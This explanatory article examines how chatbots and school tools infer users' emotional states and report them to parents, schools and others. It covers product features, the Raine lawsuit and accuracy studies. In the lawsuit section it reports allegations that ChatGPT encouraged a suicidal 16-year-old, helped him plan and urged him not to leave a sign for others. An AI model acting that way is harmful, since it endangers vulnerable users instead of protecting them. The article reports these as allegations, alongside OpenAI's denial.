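# AI-generated psychological profiles of users shared with parents, schools and other third parties

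## What does it mean for a chatbot to profile its user for someone else?

Many people write to AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about their own lives. From that writing, a computer system can infer things the user never stated, such as loneliness or trouble concentrating. A *psychological profile* is a description of a user's emotional or cognitive state, or lasting traits, that a system infers from the user's conversations. Companies, schools and legislators now want to share some of these inferences with a *recipient*, meaning a person or institution other than the user and the company. In most cases the user is under 18 and the recipient is a parent, but inferences about adults can be shared too.

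### One week of chats, five possible reports

Dana, an invented 15-year-old, uses a chatbot most days. On Monday she asks for help with a chemistry worksheet, gives up after two attempts and types "i'm too stupid for this." On Tuesday she wants a polite excuse for missing a sleepover. At one in the morning on Wednesday she writes that her friends have started a group chat without her, that she hasn't slept properly since, and "what's the point of even going in tomorrow." On Thursday she works on her English homework, a short story whose narrator believes nobody would notice if she vanished. On Saturday she asks for a banana bread recipe and jokes about her brother's cooking.

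Her mother could learn about this week in any of the following ways, or not at all.

| What her mother gets | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message and every reply, including the sleepover excuse and the jokes about her brother |
| Written profile | "Dana seems increasingly hopeless. She has trouble concentrating and tends to withdraw from people." |
| Topic summary | "Chemistry, friendships, sleep, creative writing, cooking" |
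| Safety alert | "Dana may be thinking about harming herself. Please check on her." |
| Nothing | No message of any kind |

A *topic summary* lists the subjects a user discussed over a period, without including the messages. A *safety alert* notifies a recipient when a system flags one serious risk, such as self-harm.

The transcript contains only what Dana and the chatbot wrote, so her mother has to interpret it herself. She might do it badly, but she would at least see that Thursday's narrator is a character. In the written profile, the system has already done the interpreting. Dana never used the word "hopeless"; the system inferred it from one sentence about not going in to school, and perhaps from the story. "Increasingly" is a further inference that depends on comparing earlier and later days, and Saturday counts against it. If her mother reads only the profile, she can't check any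 of this. The topic summary is closer to what Dana wrote, but the system still had to label the story either "creative writing" or "self-harm", and the choice would lead to very different conversations between Dana and her mother.

The profile also mixes claims that need different evidence. "Hopeless" describes a state that may pass within days, but "tends to withdraw from people" describes a trait that should last for months, and one declined sleepover is weak evidence that Dana has it. Recipients may also treat the two differently. A parent may wait for a bad mood to pass, while a teacher who has read that a girl is withdrawn may go on seeing her that way all year.

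Some of the claims are about thinking rather than feelings. Hopelessness and loneliness are emotional states, while trouble concentrating, confusion and fixed false beliefs are cognitive. The difference affects who has reason to want the report. A school can obviously use the knowledge that a pupil cannot follow chemistry, but its claim to know that her friends have dropped her is much less obvious.

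Unlike a safety alert, which goes out once and rests on one judgement, a running profile grows with every conversation. This gives the system more to go on than a single bad night, but an early mistake can also affect how it interprets everything that comes after. If the system mistakes a story for a confession, it may read the next tired message as confirmation.

Even the absence of a report can mislead a parent. If Dana's mother has never signed up for reports, she learns nothing from not getting one. But suppose she has a *linked account*, which joins a minor's account to a parent's so that the parent can change settings and receive alerts. She will probably take a week without alerts as a sign that Dana is fine, and she may be wrong. When testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, wrote about suicidal thoughts from newly linked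 accounts, no alert came.

### Who receives a report, and what can go wrong with it

A report's effect on Dana depends largely on who reads it. Her mother can talk to her, take her to a doctor, confiscate her phone or punish her. A teacher can give her more time on the worksheet, or quietly expect less of her. A school counsellor can assess her in person and will often call her parents afterwards. A head teacher, unlike a counsellor, can discipline her. Police officers can come to the house and, in some circumstances, take her to a hospital against her will. A report on an adult user might go to the police, or to a relative or friend the user named in advance. An adult also has more to lose at work if other people find out.

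Schools received similar reports before chatbots. *Student monitoring software* scans students' documents, emails, searches and chats on school accounts or devices and alerts staff to possible danger. Much of what researchers know about reporting comes from the use of this software, but the findings apply only partly to chatbots, because a pupil writing an essay on a school laptop is in a different situation from one confiding in a chatbot at night.

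A *false alarm* is a report that someone is in a state they are not in. If Thursday's story sets off an alert but Dana has no thought of harming herself, her mother has received a false alarm. A *missed case* is someone the system should have reported but didn't, such as a classmate who is in real danger but asks the chatbot only about homework. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A system that sends alerts on weaker evidence catches more people in danger but also frightens more families needlessly.

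The *positive predictive value* is the share of reports that are correct, which a parent who receives an alert would want to know. It depends on the *base rate*, the share of all users who are in the state the system looks for, and a low base rate lowers it. When very few users are in danger, the system can be right about almost everyone and still send mostly false alarms, because even a small error rate among the many safe users can produce more alerts than there are users in danger.

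Reporting can also have a *chilling effect*, in which people say or seek less because they expect someone to watch or report them. If Dana learns that her mother heard about Wednesday night, she may keep the next night like it to herself. The system would then have less information about her, and so would anyone who might have helped her.

### Why the idea arose

Many young people now use chatbots, and a fair share of them write about themselves. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, conducted by the research firm SSRS in March 2026. Two thirds of the children (67%) had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Among the 86% who used AI of any kind, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That 37% is a little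 under a third of all the children surveyed. Of the AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely.

The Pew Research Center got a much lower number, with 12% of American teenagers saying they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice (quoted by the Institute for Family Studies). The wording probably explains a good part of the gap. A boy who asks a chatbot how to answer a rude text has discussed a personal problem, but he might not call the answer emotional support.

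Figures from other countries are at least as high as the census. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The companion figure is the better guide to how many confide, because people also ask for advice on impersonal subjects such as algebra. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (Reuters) reports that nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. The Imagining the Digital Future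 Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots.

But the death of Adam Raine made reporting a public question. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding in it about his anxiety by the end of the year, and later told it about suicide attempts he had told nobody else about. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan. They found the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death.

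Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI's software had recorded by then. The company ran Adam's messages and images through a moderation system, a program that scores how likely content is to concern self-harm, violence or other listed subjects. By the Raines' count, it flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with a score above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats, held his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". The family's lawyers call what the feature stored a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" and say that ChatGPT used it to keep him engaged.

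If the Raines are right, the system kept a running profile of Adam but sent it to no one. Each flag is narrower than a profile because it scores a single message, and a message about self-harm can come from a novelist or from Dana doing her English homework. The steady rise in flags over four months is harder to explain that way. Yet according to the Raines, the same system gave a self-harm score of zero to the last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died, so a rule based only on that image would have missed him.

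The Raines complain that no safety device ever intervened to end the conversations, notify Adam's parents or direct him to human help, and that parents could not see what their children wrote. They allege that Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. Among other measures, they ask the court to order "mandatory reporting to parents when minor users express suicidal ideation".

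OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its answer to the court, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. This does not contradict the complaint about reporting, because the advice went to Adam and ChatGPT then had no linked accounts through which an alert could reach his parents.

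The suit is now one of the ChatGPT cases in a coordinated California proceeding, according to *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI that October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had introduced linked accounts and parental alerts a month after the Raines sued, and legislation followed.

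### Telling someone, or keeping it private

People who favor telling someone point out that the company may be the only party that knows a user is in danger. A parent at home can sit with a child through a bad night or drive to a clinic, which a chatbot cannot do. Children often do not speak up. When Common Sense Media asked chatbot users who had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was not OK, a third had told a trusted adult and just over half had not. Supporters also compare the chatbot's duties with those of a human in the same position. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* cites a 29-year-old woman who turned to ChatGPT for help with a suicide note, and notes that a human therapist would have had to report the danger she was in. Supporters also consider a missed case, which can end in death, much worse than a false alarm, which gives a family an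 awkward and upsetting evening.

One argument for privacy is that people may find it easier to confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to read the messages. In the European survey that Reuters reported, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, against 37% for psychologists, although 61% found it easy with their parents. If so, reporting would make people less willing to confide, and those with most reason to fear a reader would stop first, such as a girl who writes about a violent father or a boy who thinks he may be gay and knows his parents would disapprove. Reports may also be wrong. OpenAI warned when it introduced parental alerts that its system "might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger", as Quartz reported. In September 2025, Axios noted, the company was still declining to refer self-harm cases to police, and gave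 privacy as its reason. Few defenders of privacy want absolute secrecy, and many would accept *conditional confidentiality*, a promise to keep what someone says private except in cases stated beforehand, such as serious danger.

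## What do chatbots report to parents and schools today?

No major chatbot appears to send parents a written account of a child's emotional state. Parents can instead get a warning that their child may be in danger, a list of subjects, or a weekly count of hours. Schools can get more detail. SchoolAI, which sells classroom chatbots, gives teachers a dashboard with a mood label beside a pupil's name and a summary of what the pupil has and hasn't understood.

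| System | Recipient | What the recipient gets | Is it a psychological profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Parent | A warning that names the type of danger | No, a safety alert |
| Meta AI | Parent | A list of topics, and warnings about suicide or self-harm | No, a topic summary and a safety alert |
| Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters | Parent | Time spent and favourite characters | No |
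| Bark, a monitoring app | Parent or school | Alerts on subjects such as depression or violence | Only in part, since each alert covers one concern |
| Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools | School staff | Warnings about listed dangers | No, a safety alert |
| Sonar, a texting service with human coaches | The coach | Background on earlier contact, and concerns the software has flagged | Possibly, depending on what the background contains |
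| SchoolAI | Teacher and school leaders | Mood labels, summaries and the chats themselves | Yes, though mostly about schoolwork |

### ChatGPT

A parent can get alerts from ChatGPT only after parent and child have linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept it, Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI now places teenagers in a restricted version of ChatGPT automatically, with or without a linked parent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this includes anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whose age the company's software estimates at under 18.

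OpenAI has gradually expanded the range of dangers it alerts parents to. When the alerts launched on September 29, 2025, they covered only signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). On July 13, 2026, in an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch notice, OpenAI said it would also tell parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The company does not intend these alerts for fiction, gaming, talk about news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. On August 18, it announced alerts about disordered eating.

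An alert about a ban is more reliable than one about self-harm, because OpenAI knows whether it has banned an account but can only infer whether a child is thinking of self-harm. The ban itself may still be a mistake. According to OpenAI's help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents may also start to receive notices when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence. Spoken conversations can't trigger either of those notices, and the alerts about disordered eating don't cover Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT that carry out longer tasks and write code.

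Software looks for signs of possible self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. Reviewers also check concerns about disordered eating, while alerts about violence may go through a different process. Human review should help in cases like Dana's short story, because a person can usually tell homework from a confession. But a stranger may also read what Dana wrote before her mother hears about it. Neither the launch notice nor the help page gives the reviewers' qualifications or says how many alerts they have approved.

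Dana's mother would then receive a brief description of the type of concern, perhaps with advice on where to find help. She would not see the messages behind it, and OpenAI's support staff cannot give them to her. This keeps most of Dana's conversations private, but her mother can only find out whether the alert is a false alarm by talking to Dana. OpenAI advises parents to have that conversation, asking about immediate safety and listening without judgement.

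Dana can look up which controls her mother has set. But the help page doesn't describe any message to the teenager when an alert goes out, so Dana might first learn of the alert from her mother.

Either Dana or her mother can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. If Dana does it, OpenAI tells her mother. That notice may worry her mother more than anything Dana wrote. Dana may be hiding something, or she may only want back the image generator her mother switched off. A parent can also decline the alerts, and they stop once OpenAI identifies the user as an adult. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to choose one person for ChatGPT to notify.

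ChatGPT's parental controls do not give parents the running record that the Raines' lawyers called a psychiatric profile. Parents can switch off ChatGPT's memory feature, but the controls do not let them read what it has stored. Parents can receive safety alerts, but the alerts are unreliable. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them.

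### Meta AI

Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* describes a topic summary that the company began showing parents in April 2026. It covers Meta AI, the assistant inside Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. A parent who supervises a teenager's account can open a tab and see which subjects the teenager asked about over the past seven days. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the tab shows at most ten topics at a time and neither the questions nor the answers. The teenager can see the topics too, so Dana would know what her mother had been shown, which she might not with a ChatGPT alert.

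Meta sorts chats into 16 broad topics. Judging by its examples, Dana's mother would probably see the chemistry listed as Academics, the banana bread as Lifestyle, the short story as Writing, and the sleepover and the group chat as Relationships. If the software detected the lost sleep, she would also see Health and Well-being, with physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery listed under it, because Meta lists every sub-topic once a teenager has touched on any of them. Her mother couldn't tell from the list that Dana has written nothing about drugs.

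The summary also covers questions that Meta AI declined to answer. For example, Meta does not let the assistant discuss eating disorders with teenagers, but a teenager's question about them still adds a topic to the parents' list. Very short messages may not add a topic. If the software can't identify a chat's topic, the parent sees a notice that no topics are available yet and could easily conclude that the child hasn't been using the assistant.

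A topic summary doesn't describe how Dana feels, so it is not a psychological profile. Her mother has to guess whether "Health and Well-being" means a sprained ankle or a month of despair. Meta recommends that parents look at the topics with their teenager and use them to start a conversation. That seems sensible, although it will probably be easier for families who already talk.

Meta added safety alerts for parents in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for chats in which teenagers refer, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta says it will do this while it improves its detection, so the review may not be permanent. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta's policy is to alert the parent.

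Under that policy, a reviewer can stop an alert about a plainly harmless chat but has to let a doubtful one through, so Dana's mother would probably get an alert about a story with a despairing narrator and no mention of homework. Meta accepts that it will sometimes alarm parents without cause. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, pressed for the alerts, arguing that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know when a child may be in danger.

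The alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive them. Meta reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it gives no total, so it is unclear how many children either report covers.

### Character.AI, Gemini and Claude

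Character.AI introduced a weekly email for parents in March 2025. Parents had by then sued the company at least twice over harm to their children, Axios reported in *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The email shows how much time a teenager spent on the platform and which characters they used most, according to the company's safety pages as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. It contains no chat logs, Waters (2025) reported in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*.

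The teenager controls this feature. Dana would have to enter her mother's email address herself, and she could stop sharing later. Futurism tested the feature and found that parents get an email when a teenager turns it off, but that anyone with a working email address can open a new account. A teenager who wanted to keep her chats private could leave the old account linked and use a new one.

The report has probably become less informative since then. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says that users under 18 have been unable to hold open-ended chats with the characters since November 25, 2025, though they can still make videos and stories, and parents can still see activity reports. Time spent was never much of a guide to mood, because a boy's hours might jump when he is lonely or when he is off school for half-term.

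Google seems to have no equivalent for its chatbot, Gemini. Parents can turn Gemini on or off for a child under 13 through Family Link, Google's app for managing children's accounts. Google asks them to help the child understand that Gemini is "not a person to confide in". If a child does confide in Gemini, the response goes to the child. When Gemini detects a possible crisis over suicide or self-harm, it shows the user a link to call, text or chat with a hotline, according to Google's *An update on our mental health work*.

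ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) notes that Anthropic limits its chatbot, Claude, to adults and disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Anthropic therefore avoids the question of what to report to parents, but a 15-year-old who gets past those checks has no parent linked to the account.

### Monitoring apps

Parents who want more than the chatbot companies offer can buy separate software that reads their children's chats. Bark, a monitoring service for families and schools, already covered Gemini on Android phones and added coverage on computers in May 2026. Bark's *Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here* (2026) lists what the service looks for, including sexual content, depression, self-harm, violence and substance use. A rival, BrightCanary, claims in *Is Google Gemini Safe for Kids?* that it scans everything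 a child types and alerts parents to any concerns. Both sources are advertisements, so they are better evidence of what the companies sell than of how well it works.

Depression differs from the other items on Bark's list, which are mostly things a child might mention or do. It is a condition that lasts for weeks, and a doctor would want more than a few typed lines before diagnosing it. An alert about depression is therefore closer to a psychological profile than ChatGPT's warnings are, even though it is only a label. It might also mean less than a parent thinks, because a pupil who asks Gemini about depression for a health class uses much the same words as one who is asking for herself.

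On a computer, Bark works only while its browser extension is installed and switched on, so whoever manages the device controls whether Bark runs. For a child, that is usually a parent or the school. Bark's school product and Gaggle are both student monitoring software.

### Alongside and Sonar

Some schools give pupils a chatbot to confide in. One of these, made by Alongside, is a cartoon llama called Kiwi. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that it reaches more than 100,000 students in 19 states, from about age 9 to 18. Alongside tells school staff that what students write is confidential unless a student mentions self-harm, harm to others, abuse or harassment, in which case the app notifies staff. These exceptions are few enough that a pupil could remember them.

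How private the chat feels will depend on the school. Fredericksburg Parent (2025) describes a Virginia district where the chat is open from 7:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and a trigger word sets off an alert. The alert goes to nine people in each school, including administrators, counsellors and social workers, which is a lot of people to learn at once that a student had a bad night. One of them then checks on the student in person. The software also scans students' journals, and a student who knows that Kiwi may pass things on might not expect the same of a journal.

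Students in Putnam County, Florida, use Alongside outside school hours. In March 2026, Mollenkamp reported for the education news site EdSurge on Brittani Phillips, a school counsellor in the county. At about seven one evening in the spring of 2025, Phillips received a "severe" alert on her phone about an eighth grader. She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to work out how much danger he was in, and also called the police. He is now in ninth grade, and Phillips says he makes a point of greeting her in the hall. She believes the episode built trust with the family.

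Her account shows that a single alert, about something a boy typed to a cartoon llama chatbot, could lead within hours to conversations with his counsellor, his mother and the police. Phillips did almost everything useful that evening, in her own time, in a district short of money and mental health staff. The account can't show what would have happened without the alert, or how many severe alerts are false alarms.

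*Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) reports that students using Sonar text with human coaches, while AI gives the coaches background on past contact, suggests replies, flags concerns and helps decide who needs attention first. The coach is therefore the first person to receive the software's judgements. If the background included statements like "tends to withdraw from people", it would be an ongoing psychological profile, though the coach could ask the student whether it was true. Bonnie Mitchell, a counsellor who studies AI in mental health, warned in a news report excerpted by Point of View that AI can be fooled, whereas a therapist also picks up cues from body language. Sonar's coaches can't see those cues either, because they work by text.

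Common Sense Media tested Sonar and Alongside with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Five people held more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps, posing as young users with problems that ranged from school stress to serious illness. They rated Sonar's risk as minimal and Alongside's as low. When the testers staged crises, a real person called the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The school apps' software missed warning signs much as other chatbots do, but people could catch the mistakes. Common Sense Media attributes the good ratings to those people.

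That safeguard depends on what the software passes on. Alongside marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as carrying no risk, and a counsellor who relied on the dashboard might have missed it. This is arguably worse than no report, because reading "Risk Level: None" gives a counsellor a reason to stop wondering about a student. Alongside was also poor at spotting eating disorders, though Elsa Friis, who leads its product and clinical care, told Prothero that it had since improved how it handles them. The testers worried that Sonar's coaches would come to approve the suggested replies without much thought.

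The testers rated a third app, Wysa, as unacceptable. Teenagers can download it on their own, and the testers found that they could leave its suicide crisis steps without any follow-up. Jo Aggarwal, Wysa's chief executive, rejected the finding because the testers had used the free adult app instead of the youth version, which the company sells to schools and counselling services. Depending on what a school buys, the youth version can alert it when a student clicks through to call a crisis hotline. Such an alert doesn't require guessing the student's state of mind, because the student has already asked for help, but it would miss students who don't ask.

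### SchoolAI

SchoolAI's reports come closest to a psychological profile, although its chatbot helps with lessons and pupils don't necessarily go to it to confide. Teachers can read every chat as it happens on a dashboard called Mission Control, according to Roberts (2025) in *How SchoolAI protects students with real-time safety monitoring*. If a pupil expresses sadness or mentions bullying, an alert appears at the top of the screen. Self-harm and sexual content also trigger an email. The teacher can pause the chat, tell a counsellor or call the parents.

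This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's or Meta's. Neither company alerts a parent just because a child is sad, and most sad children are in no danger.

The dashboard also describes pupils who are merely stuck. An example in SchoolAI's *Mission Control* shows a card for a pupil named Declan, with the status "frustrated" and a note that he needs targeted support. After the lesson, the software summarises each pupil's strengths and gaps and sorts the class into groups called Excelling, Proficient and Growing. If Dana had done her chemistry in SchoolAI on Monday, "i'm too stupid for this" might well have produced a card like Declan's. It would describe her emotional state and what she can't yet do, both of which the software would have inferred from her conversation.

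Such a card could be very useful to a teacher with thirty pupils, because it describes something happening now and the teacher can walk over and help. She can also open the chat, so she is better placed than Dana's mother to notice a wrong label. But nobody has checked the label before her, and during a busy lesson she may not check it either. A mood label will probably be out of date by lunchtime, but the software's groups are meant to guide the next lesson, so a pupil who gave up early on a bad Monday could start Tuesday in the lowest group.

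SchoolAI also advertises that school leaders and coaches can see pupils' thinking across every classroom, every day. Teachers choose the chatbot's safeguards and limits, within boundaries set by the district. The company mentions no way for pupils to see their own cards, correct them or turn them off.

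## How accurately can a model judge a user's state of mind?

Current models are fairly good at noticing a plain statement about suicide but much worse at judging depression or personality from ordinary chats. Even a good detector can send more false alarms than correct alerts, because few users are in danger in any one week.

### From messages to a report

A system that turns chats into reports usually works in four steps, though a simple one may skip the second or third.

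A classifier, a program like the one that flagged Adam Raine's messages, scores each message for a subject such as self-harm, often with a number between 0 and 1. Classifiers use little enough computing power to run on everything a user types, but one that scores each message alone doesn't take earlier messages into account.

Second, a language model reads a longer stretch of conversation and rates or summarises it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) prints one set of instructions for this, in which the model must describe the speaker's emotional tone, pick out cues to personality, justify its judgement in two or three sentences and then score five traits from 1 to 5. The format has no option for "can't tell", so a model that follows it will score conscientiousness even for someone who talked only about football.

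Third, the system combines results over time, perhaps by counting the flagged messages in a week or by keeping notes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes notes called safety summaries, which record earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can answer more carefully in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and describes them as a guide for the chatbot, without mentioning parents.

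Finally, if the combined score is above a threshold, the system sends a report or, as OpenAI does, passes the case to a human reviewer. Companies can move the threshold. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier had sometimes underestimated how severe content was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should.

Suppose a classifier gives 0.55 to Dana's tired message on Wednesday, 0.85 to Thursday's short story, and near zero to everything else. A rule that reports any message above 0.8 would alert her mother because of the story, and so would a rule that requires two messages above 0.5 in a week. Now suppose a language model reads Thursday's chat from the beginning, finds that the story was for an English assignment, and lowers its score to 0.05. Then neither rule would send an alert. Whether her mother should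 hear about Wednesday's message depends on how bad the night was, which the score doesn't measure.

How often a model's warnings are correct depends heavily on the threshold for flagging a conversation. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the September 2025 batch, one positive result was enough to flag a conversation. Clinicians read the 276 flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had not caught, and confirmed 45 of them (16%). For the December batch, the researchers required three positive results, and clinicians confirmed 35 of 68 (51%). The stricter rule gave clinicians fewer false alarms to read, but it may also have missed some real cases.

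Changing the model changes the number of reports too. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2% of them, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The three models disagreed on only 204 items, but a company that used Claude would flag about 50% more cases than one that used GPT-5. The models' agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

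### What counts as the right answer

Researchers can't directly observe how a user felt, so they usually check a model's judgement against answers to a questionnaire or clinicians' judgements.

The PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for depression, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so it can help to test a system that looks for depression but not one that looks for suicidal thoughts. A score of 10 or more on either usually counts as at least moderate symptoms, but it isn't a diagnosis. Someone who scores 9 may feel much the same as someone who scores 10, even though the cutoff puts them in different groups. People can also understate their symptoms, which seems especially likely for a teenager who thinks her parents will see the answers.

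Clinicians can apply more judgement, but they usually see only the same words as the model, so they have no better way of knowing whether a story was written for English class. They also disagree with each other. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) had four mental health professionals label possible crises turn by turn. Their agreement scored between 0.51 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians in a study by Stamatis and colleagues agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, but they had a simpler question to answer, and high agreement is easier to reach when most conversations are harmless and everyone nearly always answers "no".

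Other studies use invented conversations, in which the writer decides who is in danger. The correct answer is then certain, but the conversations may not resemble real ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that most existing collections of real text have a similar problem, because they come from public sites such as Reddit, where people go for help, and miss the more ambiguous way people express suicidal thoughts in private. Dana, at one in the morning, wasn't trying to explain herself to anybody, unlike someone posting on a support forum.

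All these methods judge either a text or a user's state over a recent two-week period. They don't show which users would have come to harm without an alert, which is what a parent most wants to know.

### Depression and personality

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of whether chats reveal depression, found that they reveal it slightly. The study collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. Of the 766 participants, 195 scored 10 or more.

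On average, the people with more symptoms had 14.2% of their ChatGPT conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. They blamed themselves or expressed hopelessness in 2.0% of conversations, compared with 0.7%, and used more words such as "I" and "me". Dana's Wednesday night fits this pattern rather well. But a night-shift worker would fit it too, as would a mother who is up with her baby and wants to know whether a rash is serious.

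These differences were too small to be much use in predicting who had scored 10 or more. Given one random person from each side of that cutoff, the researchers' best method gave the higher score to the one with more symptoms 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its normal threshold, the method found 48.7% of the people who had scored 10 or more, and 34.1% of those it flagged had scored that high. It made about 95 correct flags and 184 false alarms, and missed about 100 cases. A quarter of the whole group had scored 10 or more, so flagging people at random would have been right about 25% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the method is too weak for screening.

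The study counted words in categories such as pronouns and anxiety, then used a standard statistical formula to make a prediction. Having a modern language model read someone's whole chat history would probably reveal more, but it's unclear how much more. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), methods that use large language models have so far been about as accurate as older trained systems at screening for depression and anxiety. The study's participants knew they were handing over their chats, and people with the most painful histories may have been the least willing to take part.

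Personality is no easier to judge from chats. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) trained models on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to place each person in one of three groups on each of five traits. The models beat chance in several cases. They did particularly well on extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms, so a baseline of 40% would become about 58%.

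*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the models were right at most 61% of the time. They were least accurate on conscientiousness, which is probably the trait a school would most like to know about. They did better on agreeableness and emotional stability, and with longer chat histories. An advertiser could make money from guesses this accurate, because a wrong guess wastes only one advertisement. Errors matter much more when a teacher uses the guesses to decide how to treat pupils, and the guesses would be wrong for about four pupils in ten.

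### Signs of danger

Suicidal thoughts are easier to detect when the user states them. The best evidence from real conversations comes from the Ash audit, in which clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the language model had flagged. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594.

The system's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it caught, was 100%. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases it correctly left alone, was 99.2%. Both figures are impressive, but sensitivity was measured on only six cases, so the true value could be as low as 54%. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI. People who open a mental health app may also speak more plainly about their feelings than a teenager who drifts into the subject while doing homework.

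Models are worse at detecting suicidal thoughts in long conversations. For *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (2026), Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, at different points in therapy transcripts and invented conversations. They then asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. They scored the answers with F1, which rises towards 1 as a system catches more real cases and raises fewer false alarms. The models' scores fell as the conversations got longer, while the clinicians' average stayed at 0.86. After 200 turns, eight of the nine commercial models still scored above the clinicians' average.

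Reminding the models of their instructions restored most of what they had lost in the therapy transcripts. The problem should therefore be easier to fix in a monitoring system than in the chatbot itself, because a monitor can receive its instructions again each time it reads a conversation.

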